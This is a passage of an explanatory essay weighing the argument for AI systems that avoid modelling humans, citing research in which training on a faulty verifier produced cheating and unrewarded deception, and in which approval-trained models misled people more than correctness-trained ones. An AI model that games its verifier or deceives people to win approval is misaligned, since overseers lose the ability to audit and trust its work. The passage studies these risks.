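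The experiment was designed to make cheating likely, through the documents and the choice of tasks. It shows that training on a verifier's mistakes can cause broader misbehaviour, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### The defenders' reply

People who favour avoiding human models can accept most of this evidence. Kumar and Garrabrant expected training on human text to produce human models, and they never claimed that a verifier alone would keep a system ignorant of people. Their argument about audits also doesn't require complete ignorance, because a system that knows a great deal about people may still be easier to audit if its training never rewarded it for winning their approval.

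Wen and colleagues' experiments provide some evidence for this weaker claim. Models trained for correctness misled people far less often than models trained for approval. Both kinds had learned from human text, so the difference came from the reward.

But rewarding correctness doesn't guarantee that solutions are easy to audit, as Kirchner and colleagues showed with their hard-to-check solutions. And in Anthropic's experiment, a faulty verifier led to deception that it had never directly rewarded. A proof checker does leave much less room for this kind of cheating than a test suite, as long as the statements being proved and the checking software are sound.

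Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should decide early whether to use human models, because a system that models people badly may combine the disadvantages of both approaches. For most current language models, developers have already made that choice by pretraining on human text. A verifier can limit how much further training rewards these models for pleasing people, but it can't remove what they learned about people in pretraining.

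A system ignorant of people would also be harder to use well. Kumar and Garrabrant ask how anyone would get from a system that solves theorem proving to a better future, since someone would still have to decide which problems to solve and what to do with the answers. Hubinger is more optimistic about the economic value, arguing that solving problems such as protein folding could bring enormous benefits, including cures for major diseases, without requiring a model of human behaviour.

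Hubinger's main worry is about later AI systems. A system that can't think about people can't help researchers make later systems act in people's interests, because that work requires thinking about both people and AI. Its discoveries could still make powerful new systems easier to build. He suggests that developers might reduce this risk by focusing on technologies that could help with safety, such as computer emulation of human brains, but he is unsure whether that would work.
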